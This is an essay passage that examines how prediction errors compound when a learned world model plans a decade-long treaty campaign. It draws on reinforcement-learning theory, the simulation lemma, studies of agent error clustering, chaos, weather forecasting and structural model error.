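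MuZero normally searches with the help of a learned guide that suggests promising moves. When He and colleagues had it search without the guide, planning with the learned model failed completely in two of the three games. They concluded that the guide not only saves time but also keeps the search among moves that the model can predict well. This is a serious limitation for political strategy, because a model that learned from past diplomacy would be most reliable about campaigns like those diplomats have already run and least reliable about original strategies, which are the reason to want a better planner. MuZero could make up for this with practice, since it had 20 billion frames of experience for each Atari game, which would take more than ten years to play at normal speed.

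### What all-round competence requires

Richens and colleagues start with an agent that succeeds at many different goals and prove how much it must already know. In their proof, the agent has to bring about state $s$, take action $a$, see whether $s'$ follows, and return to $s$, repeating this $n$ times. Beforehand, it chooses whether to aim for $s'$ to follow at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. As $r$ rises, a perfect agent switches from the second goal to the first at the median number of times $s'$ would follow. If it switches at 90 out of 100, the transition has a probability of about 90%.

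So the "depth" of a goal in this theorem is a number of stages, not a length of time, and in the proof the stages are repeated trials of a single transition. A plan that takes 40 quarters isn't automatically a 40-stage goal. To guarantee that the recovered probability is within $\epsilon$ of the true value $P$, rearranging the theorem's error bound gives

$$n \ge 1 + \frac{2P(1-P)}{\epsilon^2(1-\delta)},$$

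where $\delta$ is the agent's maximum shortfall relative to the best possible agent. Halving the error takes about four times the depth.

The two-plan example required an agent to estimate a 90% chance to within three percentage points. For an agent that succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one, the theorem guarantees that accuracy only if the agent can handle goals of about 400 stages. An agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one on ten-stage goals could still have an estimate that is off by 15 points. Its estimate may be more accurate than the theorem guarantees, but its general competence alone wouldn't show that it can choose correctly between plan A and plan B.

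The guarantee is weaker still for rare events. Suppose a government has a 1% chance of falling in any quarter. An agent that achieves 41-stage goals half as often as the best possible agent could estimate that chance at 4%. This three-percentage-point error grows over longer horizons. Over 40 quarters, the true chance of at least one fall is 33%, while the agent's estimate implies about 80%.

At the other extreme, an agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no world model. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the probabilities, since it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that the best policy for an agent with a single long-term goal contains $n \log m$ bits of information about the world, where $n$ is now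 the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. With 100 states and five actions, that is 232 bits, far less than a full table of 49,500 probabilities. A coalition with one treaty to pass may therefore need much less information than an all-round political strategist, although finding the best policy can take more information than the policy itself contains.

### Does politics fit the theorem?

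The theorem's repeated bet requires that the rules never change and that the agent can always return to an earlier state. Politics breaks both assumptions. Refusing a loan changes a government, so the coalition can't run the same trial 40 times. If the rules change over time, there may be no fixed probability to recover. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that successful politicians have accurate models of their world.

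The result is less fragile in its assumption about competence. The theorem requires competence at every goal up to a certain depth, which no real agent has. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals. The models recovered from these agents still had a low average error, which fell at the predicted rate as goal depth increased. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a version that needs only good average performance.

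Hidden information is harder to handle. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to worlds that the agent can't fully see. But in the extended proof the agent can succeed by acting at random until the right state comes up, however long that takes, while the treaty coalition has only ten years. According to the paper, the result might be false if taking longer counts against the agent, and agents may not need to know the underlying world if their goals concern only what they can observe.

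Nayebi explains that when part of the state is hidden, different mechanisms can produce exactly the same observations, so good performance isn't evidence for one mechanism over another. An agent's memory has to distinguish histories with different prospects, but only when its goals test those prospects. Suppose one minister refuses the treaty out of conviction and another refuses in order to get a better offer. If a loan would win over only the second, the coalition has to learn to distinguish them, but if both would respond identically to everything the coalition might do, it can ignore their motives.

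Richens and colleagues also conclude from their theorem that an agent can't be competent at a wide range of long tasks if its world is too complex or too open for anyone to feasibly learn how it works. Anyone who thinks that societies are impossible to model can use this to argue against the possibility of an all-round political strategist, human or artificial. The argument is much weaker against a planner with one goal, a few options and the chance to learn as it goes.

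### Plans that succeed across many futures

Some plans seem to need very little detail. Money, allies and the freedom to change course are useful in most futures, so a coalition can pursue them without knowing which future is coming.

Suppose the treaty has a 30% chance of success and will face exactly one of five obstacles, such as a recession or a court challenge. The coalition can prepare for one of them, which raises the chance to 70% if that obstacle appears and does nothing otherwise. Or it can build a general fund, which raises the chance to 45% whatever happens. If all five obstacles are equally likely, preparing for one gives a 38% chance of success, so the fund is better. Preparing for one obstacle is better only if the model can assign that obstacle a probability above 37.5%. The coalition can choose the fund without much of a forecast, as long as it knows roughly how much the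 fund would raise the chance of success.

A fund also postpones the difficult predictions, since the coalition can decide whom to pay, and for what, once the obstacle is in sight.

Allies are a less convincing example. Winning over one government can alienate its neighbour, and a new member may demand a weaker treaty in return. The coalition must know a good deal about who dislikes whom before it can tell whether an ally gives it more or fewer options.

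The main objection is that rivals want the same things. Suppose the coalition's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' total spending. If both sides spend the same amount, its chance is 50%. If it alone doubles its spending, its chance rises to 67%, but if the opposing bloc does the same, the chance returns to 50% and both sides are poorer. If only the opposing bloc doubles its spending, the coalition's chance falls to 33%, so it can't opt out. In a contest like this, money is necessary but gives no lasting advantage, and a model that left out the rival's response would overestimate the plan's chance of success.

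The objection is weaker when a gain doesn't depend on having more than someone else. If the coalition pays for research that makes clean power cheaper, the treaty becomes less costly for every government, and an opponent can't cancel that gain by doing the same research.

Plans that need little detail are also plans that people can find without a world model. Foreign ministries have long known that allies and money are useful. Such plans are evidence that long-range strategy is possible, but they don't show that a superior model would beat experienced diplomats. To do that, the model would have to be better at choosing which ally to seek, what to offer it and when to spend the money, and those choices depend on details.

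## How prediction errors grow over a rollout

How far ahead a model can predict such details depends on how much new error it adds at each step and whether old errors shrink, persist or grow. Barak and Edelman drew an error curve that rises and then levels off at the error of a simple baseline. That curve is mathematically possible, but so is error that grows steadily or exponentially.

Suppose a model's one-step error is never more than $d$, whatever state it starts from. Suppose also that the dynamics, meaning the rules by which one state leads to the next, stretch differences by a factor of at most $L$. Two states that are one point apart now will then be at most $L$ points apart a step later. Write $E_n$ for the gap between the rollout and reality after $n$ steps. Each step multiplies the old gap by at most $L$ and adds a new error of at most $d$, so

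$$E_n \le L\,E_{n-1} + d.$$

A rollout that starts from the true state has $E_0 = 0$. Its error is at most $d$ after one step, $d(1+L)$ after two and $d(1+L+L^2)$ after three. After $H$ steps the limit is

$$E_H \le d\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = d\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $Hd$ when $L = 1$. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the same result for models that predict probabilities, and showed that some simple systems reach the limit exactly.

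Politics probably contains all three kinds of behaviour. If support for a treaty tends to return to its usual level after a shock, $L$ is below 1 and an error about today's support fades. The number of ratifications is more like $L = 1$: if a rollout wrongly has one government ratifying in year two, the count stays one too high from then on. If each ratification also makes the next one more likely, $L$ is above 1 and the false ratification leads to others. Over the treaty coalition's 40 quarters, the differences are very large:

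| Stretching factor $L$ | Worst case after 40 quarters | Typical error if one-step errors are random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $10d$ | $2.3d$ |
| 1 | $40d$ | $6.3d$ |
| 1.1 | $443d$ | $99d$ |

In the worst case, every one-step error is in the same direction, as when the model always overestimates support for the treaty. The last column assumes that the errors are independent, with typical size $d$, so they partly cancel.

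If the model can be wrong by up to half a point of support each quarter, the worst-case error after ten years is about 5 points for $L = 0.9$ and 20 points for $L = 1$. For $L = 1.1$ the formula gives 221 points, which is uninformative because support is measured on a scale that stops at 100. The real error has to level off at or below 100 points.

The benefit of better data also depends on the stretching factor $L$. Suppose the coalition can tolerate an error of 10 points. With $L = 1$, halving the one-step error from half a point to a quarter extends the guaranteed horizon from 20 quarters to 40. With $L = 1.1$, the same improvement extends it only from 11 quarters to 16. With $L = 0.9$, the error never reaches 10 points in either case.

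Asadi and colleagues also proved that $L$ can be the smaller of two factors, the world's and the model's. A model that smooths everything out therefore has a small $L$, but the guarantee holds only if its one-step error stays within $d$. Suppose the world multiplies a legislature's distance from its usual position by 1.1 each quarter, while the model multiplies it by 0.9. The model is then wrong by a fifth of that distance every quarter, so the guarantee covers only a legislature that hardly moves, staying within $5d$ of its usual position.

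### The simulation lemma

When a parliament can only pass a bill or reject it, error is better measured by comparing the model's probabilities with the true ones than by distance on a scale. Let $e$ be the total-variation error, which is the share of probability that would have to move between outcomes to correct the model's forecast. If a bill has a 60% chance of passing and the model gives it 59%, then $e = 0.01$.

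In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) asked how well an agent must know an unfamiliar environment before it can trust plans made in its own model. Their answer relies on the simulation lemma, which puts an upper limit on the difference between a plan's reward in the model and its reward in reality.

A thought experiment leads to the modern form of the lemma. Run the same plan in the model and in the real world side by side, starting from the same state, and match up their random events as closely as possible. At each step the two runs move to the same next state with a probability of at least $1 - e$, so the chance that they have parted within $t$ steps is at most $te$. They earn the same reward while they are together. Once they have parted, their rewards can differ by at most 1 per step if all rewards lie between 0 and 1. If $V$ is the plan's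 true expected total and $\hat V$ is the model's estimate, adding up the steps gives

$$|V - \hat V| \le e\,(0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + (H-1)) = \frac{eH(H-1)}{2}.$$

Suppose the coalition scores each quarter by the share of world emissions that the treaty covers, so a decade of full coverage scores 40. A model with $e = 0.01$ could misjudge a plan's score by up to 7.8. This maximum error grows with the square of the horizon, reaching 31.6 out of 80 over twenty years.

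That is slightly too pessimistic even for a worst case. The formula lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, which eventually comes to more probability than there is, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out. They track the chance that the two runs are still together after $t$ steps, which is at least $(1-e)^t$. This gives a limit of

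$$H - \frac{1 - (1-e)^H}{e},$$

or 6.9 instead of 7.8. The correction matters more for bad models. With $e = 0.1$ the older formula allows an error of 78 on a scale of 40, while Lobel and Parr's limit is about 30.

No smaller limit can hold in every case. For example, a treaty might in fact cover all emissions for the whole decade, while the model gives it a 1% chance each quarter of collapsing for good. Summed over the 40 quarters, the model expects total coverage of 33.1 when the truth is 40. The error is so large because the model treats a collapse as permanent. If two runs that have diverged come back together with a probability of 20% each quarter, the largest possible error falls to about 1.7.

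The coalition may care only about whether enough governments have ratified by the end of year ten. With $e = 0.01$, the probability that the two runs have diverged by then is up to $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or 33%, so the model's estimate of the chance of success could be wrong by 33 percentage points. To keep that below five points, the error per quarter must be no more than about 0.13%. Kearns and Singh calculated a number of trials sufficient to learn an adequate model. This number grows at least with the fourth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by at least 16.

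This accuracy is especially hard to reach when the state includes many governments. If a model misplaces 1% of the probability for each of 100 governments, its combined error can reach $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, in a single quarter. But the lemma has to hold for every way of scoring a plan, including one that requires all 100 predictions to be right. A planner that only needs to know whether the count reaches 60 can ignore many of these errors, and others will cancel out.

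### Experiments with robots

The formulas give the largest possible error, which may be far larger than the usual error. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) measured how error grew in practice. They began with an artificial system whose state was three numbers. A setting called the pole worked much like $L$, since disturbances died away when it was below 1 and grew when it was above 1. For each setting, they trained neural networks on 100 recorded runs to predict one step ahead. They then fed the predictions back into the networks and compared the resulting rollouts with 100 new runs.

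When the pole was well below 1, the error soon settled at a steady level. As the pole approached 1, accuracy quickly got worse. Above 1, the error grew too fast to compute or plot in practice.

Other changes had less effect on how fast the error grew. Random noise in the system raised the error but did not make the rollouts diverge faster. Increasing the state from three numbers to 81 did not either, as long as the researchers limited the numbers' total influence on each other. Without that limit, larger states made the error grow much faster.

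The same distinction matters for a treaty. Suppose half of any error about a government's position remains after a quarter, and each government shifts by 0.01 points for every point that another one shifts. With ten governments, an error that affects all of them equally shrinks each quarter to $0.5 + 9 \times 0.01 = 0.59$ of its size. With 100 governments, it grows each quarter by a factor of $0.5 + 99 \times 0.01 = 1.49$. Many governments that act separately may therefore be easier to predict than a smaller group whose members follow each other closely.

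Lambert and colleagues also tested three standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, moving a robot arm to a target and keeping a quadcopter level. They added recordings from a real 27-gram quadcopter and a four-legged walking robot. The size and shape of the error varied greatly between systems, and no type of model was best on all of them. Their main conclusion was that the dynamics of the system often affect accuracy much more than the model's design or training. On the real quadcopter, predictions were better when the measurements were further apart, even though the same number of steps covered more time. The coalition might likewise do better to predict yearly changes than quarterly ones, if it can do without the quarterly detail.

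In most cases, by the time the error levelled off, the predictions were already useless for controlling the robot. On the artificial system, the neural networks had about the same error as a baseline that always predicted zero. This was partly because the experiment applied random actions to the system, and their effect changed from run to run in a way that no model could learn. Without these actions, the predictions were about 100 times more accurate.

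These results support Barak and Edelman's curve for stable systems, but they show that the height at which it levels off depends on how much of the disturbance a model can learn. Political systems may be stable in some respects and unstable in others, and experiments on robots can't establish which respects are stable.

### When errors come in clusters

Some plans, like plan A, fail completely if any step goes wrong. If each of the $n$ steps has an independent chance $e$ of failing, then, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows,

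$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n \le \exp(-en).$$

A 40-step plan succeeds 67% of the time if each step has a 1% chance of failing, but only 13% of the time if that chance is 5%. Both figures assume that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to repair.

Researchers can test the formula on language-model agents, which carry out long tasks by choosing one action after another. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked jobs in simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. The models passed 93% of the jobs when doing them one at a time. Given each model's record on single jobs, the formula predicts that 41% of attempts at 20-job chains would succeed. The actual figure was 74%, excluding two of the 11 chains because no model ever finished them.

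Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. A model that can handle the early jobs in a chain tends to handle the later ones too, so successes occur together, much as a good political climate made all ten governments in plan A more likely to agree. The grading also skipped some intermediate checks, which made the chains easier to pass. The study shows that the formula failed to predict the scores, but it can't separate these two effects, so it's unclear how much of the gap reflects the agents' ability. Failures also occurred together. In 169 of the 219 failed runs, the agent did the work correctly and went wrong only in delivering the answer, and 167 of those runs came from two chains.

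Dependence between errors can also make a long run worse. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, give the example of an agent that tries to open a door and wrongly assumes it succeeded. The agent plans to enter the next room, and it may keep relying on the same belief even after it fails to get through. Song and Cai therefore use the independence formula only as a reference point.

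There is good evidence that this happens. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in repeated runs of the same tasks, when an agent departed from the usual sequence of actions, its next action was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. In another set of 2,518 runs, agents seldom noticed their own mistakes and often did not recover from the first one. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), agents succeeded in 40.1% of runs that had no visible errors, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and error messages took up at least two-fifths of the text. Hard tasks produce both more errors and more failures, so the errors themselves probably account for only part of that difference.

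*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) makes the stronger claim that flawless runs become rare faster than a constant error rate would imply, and suggests that this is because agents seldom detect and undo early mistakes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the independence formula already assumes that agents never undo mistakes. The chance of a first mistake would also have to rise as the run goes on.

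A model with two conditions, on track and off track, can account for both kinds of dependence. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its steps wrong on average. If the errors are independent, only 1.5% of 40-step runs are flawless, and most runs contain a few scattered mistakes. Now suppose an agent on track has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and an agent off track has a 9% chance of getting back. The average error rate is still 10%, but about 61% of runs are flawless, and the others contain about ten wrong steps each.

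*World Model Science* (Song and Cai, 2027) found this kind of clustering in tests on a simulated shop's customer service. It compared the state of the world implied by an agent's actions with the true state. The errors came in larger bursts than independent errors with the same average rate would produce, and a two-condition model captured more of the pattern.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that the independence of errors is a useful baseline assumption for comparing results, but not an established law. It finds that outcomes tend to be either fine or badly derailed. In Vending-Bench, for example, a test in which language models run a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it melted down and rarely recovered. These meltdowns showed no clear link to the model running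 out of room for its records, and no general theory yet predicts when they will happen.

Recovery seems to depend on the task. In simulated household jobs, Song and Cai found that agents quickly gave up false beliefs but often lost correct ones too.

When a planner averages over all its rollouts, a few derailed ones can lead it to choose the wrong plan. Suppose a treaty plan has a 30% chance of success, but one rollout in ten derails and always ends in success. The average comes to 37%, so the planner would rank the treaty plan above one with a true chance of 35%.

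Each action these agents took also produced a real result, such as an error message or a door that stayed shut, which gave them a chance to notice a mistake. A rollout has no real results to correct a wrong prediction, so the error shrinks only if the simulated dynamics happen to reduce it. The findings on agents are therefore better evidence about carrying out a 40-step plan than about simulating one in advance.

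### Drift away from the training data

The formula for $E_H$ assumes that the one-step error never exceeds $d$, but a learned model is usually accurate only near the states in its training data. In ordinary training, the model always predicts the next state from a real one, whereas in a rollout it predicts from its own output. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) explains that a model trained this way was not trained on imperfect histories, so an error at one step carries over to the next and compounds.

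A small change to the recursion shows how much this can matter. Suppose the one-step error is $d$ on real states and rises by $k$ for every unit that the rollout has strayed from them. Then

$$E_n \le L\,E_{n-1} + (d + k\,E_{n-1}) = (L + k)\,E_{n-1} + d.$$

If $L = 0.9$ and $k = 0.2$, the combined factor is 1.1. The worst-case error after 40 steps then rises from $10d$ to $443d$, even though the political system itself is stable.

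*Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (Cai and Lin, 2026) derives a more general version of this formula and studies the drift in a learned weather model. Cai and Lin trained a classifier to distinguish the model's one-step forecasts from real weather. The maps looked alike to the eye, but the classifier was right almost 100% of the time, so the model's input was already unfamiliar at its second step. Between six hours and seven days ahead, a measure of the difference between the forecasts and real weather rose from 0.007 to 1.1, and the average temperature error rose from 0.6 to 2.6 degrees.

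Both figures might have risen anyway, because weather further ahead is harder to predict. To separate this cause from the effect of feeding predictions back into the model, Cai and Lin had the model predict the weather at the target time in a single step. The error then grew more slowly, which suggests that feeding predictions back caused part of the growth.

A treaty model could drift in the same way. It might predict each party's seats fairly well and still, after three simulated years, predict a coalition of two parties that have always refused to work together. The historical record contains no such coalition, so the model's next predictions about the treaty would be little better than guesses.

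An original strategy can also take a rollout into unfamiliar situations, as unusual moves did with MuZero, even if the model has made no mistake so far. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma that divides the error into a part from the model's average error on its training data and a part from the difference between the plan and the behaviour that produced the data.

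Drift can also have a consistent direction. *LongForcing* (2026) found that the internal values of video-generating world models moved further from normal once a rollout went past the length used in training, and kept moving in the same direction. Such errors don't cancel out as random errors would, so the worst-case column of the table may be the better guide for a drifting model.

Training a model on its own outputs and keeping rollouts short can both reduce error growth, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no remedy so far eliminates it. *LongForcing* points out that a test of the first few steps can't reveal failures that begin later, so a treaty model could pass every one-year test and still go badly wrong in the fifth simulated year. The coalition would need ten years of history for each trial of a full 40-quarter rollout.

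## Chaos and structural error

A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but turns tiny differences in its starting state into large ones. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on starting conditions. On average the gap between two nearly identical states grows exponentially, so an error of $d$ in the starting data becomes

$$E(t) = d\,e^{kt}$$

after time $t$, where $k$ is the growth rate. (In a rollout, $k$ is the logarithm of the stretching factor $L$.) If a planner can tolerate an error of $D$, the forecast stays useful until $E(T) = D$, which gives

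$$T = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{D}{d}.$$

When $D$ is the error of the baseline, $T$ is the predictability horizon.

Because the forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, extending it takes large gains in precision. Suppose the error in the treaty coalition's estimate of public support doubles every year, and the coalition can tolerate an error of 16 points. A poll that is off by one point then stays useful for four years. Making the sampling error ten times smaller would add only 3.3 years, and pollsters would have to interview about 100 times as many people. If the error doubled every ten years instead, the original poll would stay useful for 40 years. The growth rate therefore affects the forecast horizon much more than the quality of the poll does.

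### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) works out the growth rate for a simplified pinball table. Three disks of radius $R = 2$ cm stand in a triangle with gaps of $G = 5$ cm between them, and a ball bounces among them without friction. A ball that hits a disk at a distance $b$ off-centre meets the surface at an angle $\theta$, where $b = R\sin\theta$, and its path turns by $2\theta$.

A second ball, off by a further $db$, strikes at an angle that differs by $d\theta = db/(R\cos\theta)$ and leaves in a direction that differs by $2\,d\theta$. By the time both have crossed the gap, the distance between them is at least

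$$2G\,d\theta = \frac{2G}{R\cos\theta}\,db \;\ge\; \frac{2G}{R}\,db = 5\,db.$$

The error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, reaches at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows about 3.3 predictable bounces. Each thousandfold improvement in accuracy adds $\ln 1000/\ln 5$, or about 4.3 bounces. Quantum mechanics rules out accuracy much finer than the size of an atom, however intelligent the forecaster, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

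Some people are still much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. They win by keeping the ball away from the disks, where nobody can predict its path.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-measured example, because forecasters check their predictions against the outcome every day. Lorenz (1975) reported in *Climatic Predictability* that small errors in large atmospheric models double every two to four days. If nothing else limited forecasts, better measurements could always extend them by a few days.

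*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small-scale errors make the atmosphere harder to predict. Errors about a storm system double in about three days. Errors about the clouds inside it double faster, and errors about the eddies inside the clouds faster still. These small errors then spread to larger scales and spoil the forecast of the storm.

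Palmer illustrates the effect with a weather model that is accurate for seven days and divides the atmosphere into boxes. Halving the size of the boxes removes some error, but the remaining errors are on a smaller scale, where they might double twice as fast. The improvement then adds only half as much time as the original seven days, the next halving adds a quarter, and so on:

$$7 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}.$$

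In the formula for $T$, the growth rate $k$ rises as the starting error $d$ falls, so the horizon never passes a fixed limit. When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion behave this way. Durran and Gingrich (2014) also suggest that large-scale errors may often be what limits forecasts of medium-sized weather systems.

Simulations support the limit. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran a physics-based model with smaller and smaller differences in its starting state. The horizon grew as the logarithmic formula predicts until the differences were about 10% of today's measurement errors. Further reductions extended the horizon less, and it levelled off at 12 to 13 days by their criterion.

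Real weather forecasts have improved slowly. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that forecasts for three to ten days ahead gained about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast became as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. If errors double every three days, cutting the starting error by a fifth would give the same one-day gain.

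The record since then is mixed. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) found no clear recent gain in how many days the main single forecast from ECMWF, the European weather centre, stays highly accurate, although its errors at six days were the lowest yet. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls that year's overall improvement the largest in more than a decade. According to Haiden (2026), the centre's AI system is 10–15% more skilful at forecasting temperature near the ground than its physics-based model, which had improved by about 1% a year.

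### What AI weather models reveal

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of records instead of solving the equations of physics, which makes them the closest existing analogue to a learned political world model. They forecast very well but simulate error growth incorrectly. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) started the AI model Pangu-Weather several times from states that differed by a thousandth of normal measurement error. Such differences grow extremely fast at first in a physics-based model, but in Pangu-Weather they grew slowly, and after three days their energy was about 100,000 times too small.

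Selz and Craig (2026) tested Pangu-Weather and five other AI weather models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Taken literally, Pangu-Weather's results imply that better measurements could extend forecasts forever. Some of the models appeared to have a limit on how far ahead they could forecast, but it came from numerical noise, and in two of them the noise vanished when the model ran on a different type of processor. Still, at the size of today's measurement errors, Pangu-Weather's errors grew mostly realistically. A treaty model could likewise make good forecasts and still be a poor guide to how far ahead it can forecast.

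Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the two-week limit. Using GraphCast, another AI model, and the weather that followed each starting time, they worked out which small changes to the starting state would have produced the best forecast. Across 732 starting times in 2020, these changes cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average and always by at least 77%. The changes were about as large as ordinary measurement errors. When Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting states to 32 days of weather, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

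Nobody can use this method to forecast, since it requires knowing the future. The changes to the starting states also partly made up for GraphCast's flaws. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The 21% reduction is decent evidence that better starting data would help. The 33-day result is much weaker evidence about how predictable the atmosphere is, because someone who already knows the outcome can find a starting state that makes a flawed model match it. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question.

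AI models may forecast so well partly because they leave out detail. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained networks on a toy atmosphere in which a few slow variables interact with many fast ones. Networks that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than networks that saw everything. They had learned the average effect of the fast variables without the rapid error growth they cause. Pangu-Weather fits this pattern, since the version with 24-hour steps is useful for 9.3 days and the version with one-hour steps for only 2.0 days. However, the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so accumulated error may explain some of that difference.

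By analogy, a model of party blocs might forecast a parliament further ahead than a model of every member. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn that simplified models with missing variables can fail to reproduce how a system responds to a push from outside. A loan or a tariff is such a push, so leaving out detail could improve the coalition's forecasts while worsening its predictions about the effects of interventions.

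### Climate without weather

A system's statistics can be predictable even when its path is not. For example, nobody can say whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular day ten years from now, but July that year will almost certainly be warmer than January.

Lorenz distinguished two questions about climate. One is whether next winter, or the next century, will be colder than normal, given the present state of the climate. The other is how the climate would differ if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The second question calls for an interventional prediction, and answering it doesn't require predicting the order of events or even whether the doubling will happen. The coalition asks a similar question about how a loan programme would change the share of governments that ratify.

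Slow parts of a system can make the statistics of the fast parts predictable. Sea temperatures, for example, change more slowly than the weather. If a warm patch of ocean makes wet winters more common, a forecaster who knows that the patch will last can predict a wetter winter without predicting any single storm. Lorenz gives an extreme example, the forecast that the next ice age will not begin within the next century.

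Averaging can also extend how far ahead forecasts are useful. Lorenz suggested that annual averages might be predictable two years ahead and ten-year averages 20 years ahead. Measurements reported in *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza, 2017) support the general idea, with forecasts staying skilful for longer when they concern large areas and slow changes. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for severe weather, about a month for large weather patterns and about a season for unusual conditions in the global circulation.

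In politics, the slow variables that Kosoy would plan around play a similar role to sea temperatures. Everyone who will be over 30 in 20 years is already over 10, so the future age mix of an electorate is largely settled, apart from migration and deaths. Power stations last for decades, and constitutions are hard to change. A country with many new coal plants will probably still find a climate treaty expensive in ten years, whoever governs it.

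A system can also stay in one pattern for a long time and then switch to another, as the Earth's climate does between ice ages and warm periods. Lorenz noticed that the longer each pattern lasts, the easier it is to predict next year, but the harder it is to learn what a change in conditions would do, because even a long record may cover only one pattern. Fifty years of data from a stable two-party system may be of very little use for predicting how that country would behave with five parties.

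Nor do the statistics have to be predictable. AI Impacts points out that the probabilities of different behaviours could themselves change chaotically.

### Rules that are slightly wrong

So far, the forecaster's main problem has been uncertainty about the present. Structural error, which is error in the model's rules, limits forecasts too, and better measurement doesn't remove it. With a starting error of $d$ and up to $s$ of new error from the rules at each step, the worst case after $n$ steps of a rollout with $L$ above 1 is

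$$E_n = L^n\left(d + \frac{s}{L-1}\right) - \frac{s}{L-1}.$$

Once $d$ is well below $s/(L-1)$, measuring the present more precisely helps very little. If $L$ is 1.1 per quarter and $s$ is half a point, $s/(L-1)$ is five points. A coalition that starts with an error of one point and can tolerate 20 has a guaranteed horizon of about 15 quarters. Perfect knowledge of the present would extend it to 17. Halving the structural error would extend it to between 19 and 20 without better data.

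Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that structural error is worse than uncertainty about the starting state. A forecaster with perfect rules can run many simulations from slightly different starting points and count how often each outcome occurs, which gives sound probabilities even when the path is unpredictable. If the rules of a nonlinear model are slightly wrong, the probabilities it produces can be badly wrong, and running more simulations doesn't correct them.

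Their example is a fish pond. Let $x$ be the fish population as a share of the maximum. The model and the real pond follow

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t) \quad\text{and}\quad x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)\left[1 - 0.08\left(x_t - \tfrac12\right)^2\right].$$

From the same starting point, the two never differ by more than half a percentage point after one step. Suppose the forecaster knows that the population is between 29.99% and 30.01%. After eight steps, every simulation puts it between 42% and 48%, while the real population is between 32% and 37%. The model gives no probability to the real outcome, so if the coalition chose a policy based on this forecast, it would be certain of a range that is wrong.

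The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors reply that such examples prove less than they seem to. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2019), Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg compare structural error with ordinary chaos, where almost any small change in the starting state grows quickly. For structural error to be equally damaging, almost any small change in the equations would have to ruin the forecast quickly. The mathematical results on unstable equations establish the weaker claim that some small change would alter the system's overall behaviour, possibly only in the very long run. In a paper on climate science, Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) argue that the harm from structural error depends on what scientists want to know and over what period.

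The fish pond supports this reply. Its long-run average population is 50% in the model and only about a quarter of a percentage point lower in reality, even though the two paths differ completely within ten steps. Someone could safely use the model to decide how much fish food to order for the next 50 years.

Other small changes do alter the long-run pattern. If we replace the 4 in the model's equation with a number just below 3.828, the population usually varies irregularly forever. Just above 3.828, it settles into a cycle that repeats every three steps. A small structural error can therefore be disastrous, as Frigg and colleagues argue, but need not be, as Winsberg and his co-authors argue. The coalition could look for the danger by changing its model's rules in many plausible ways and checking whether the same plan still comes out best, although this can't cover a mechanism that nobody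 has thought of.

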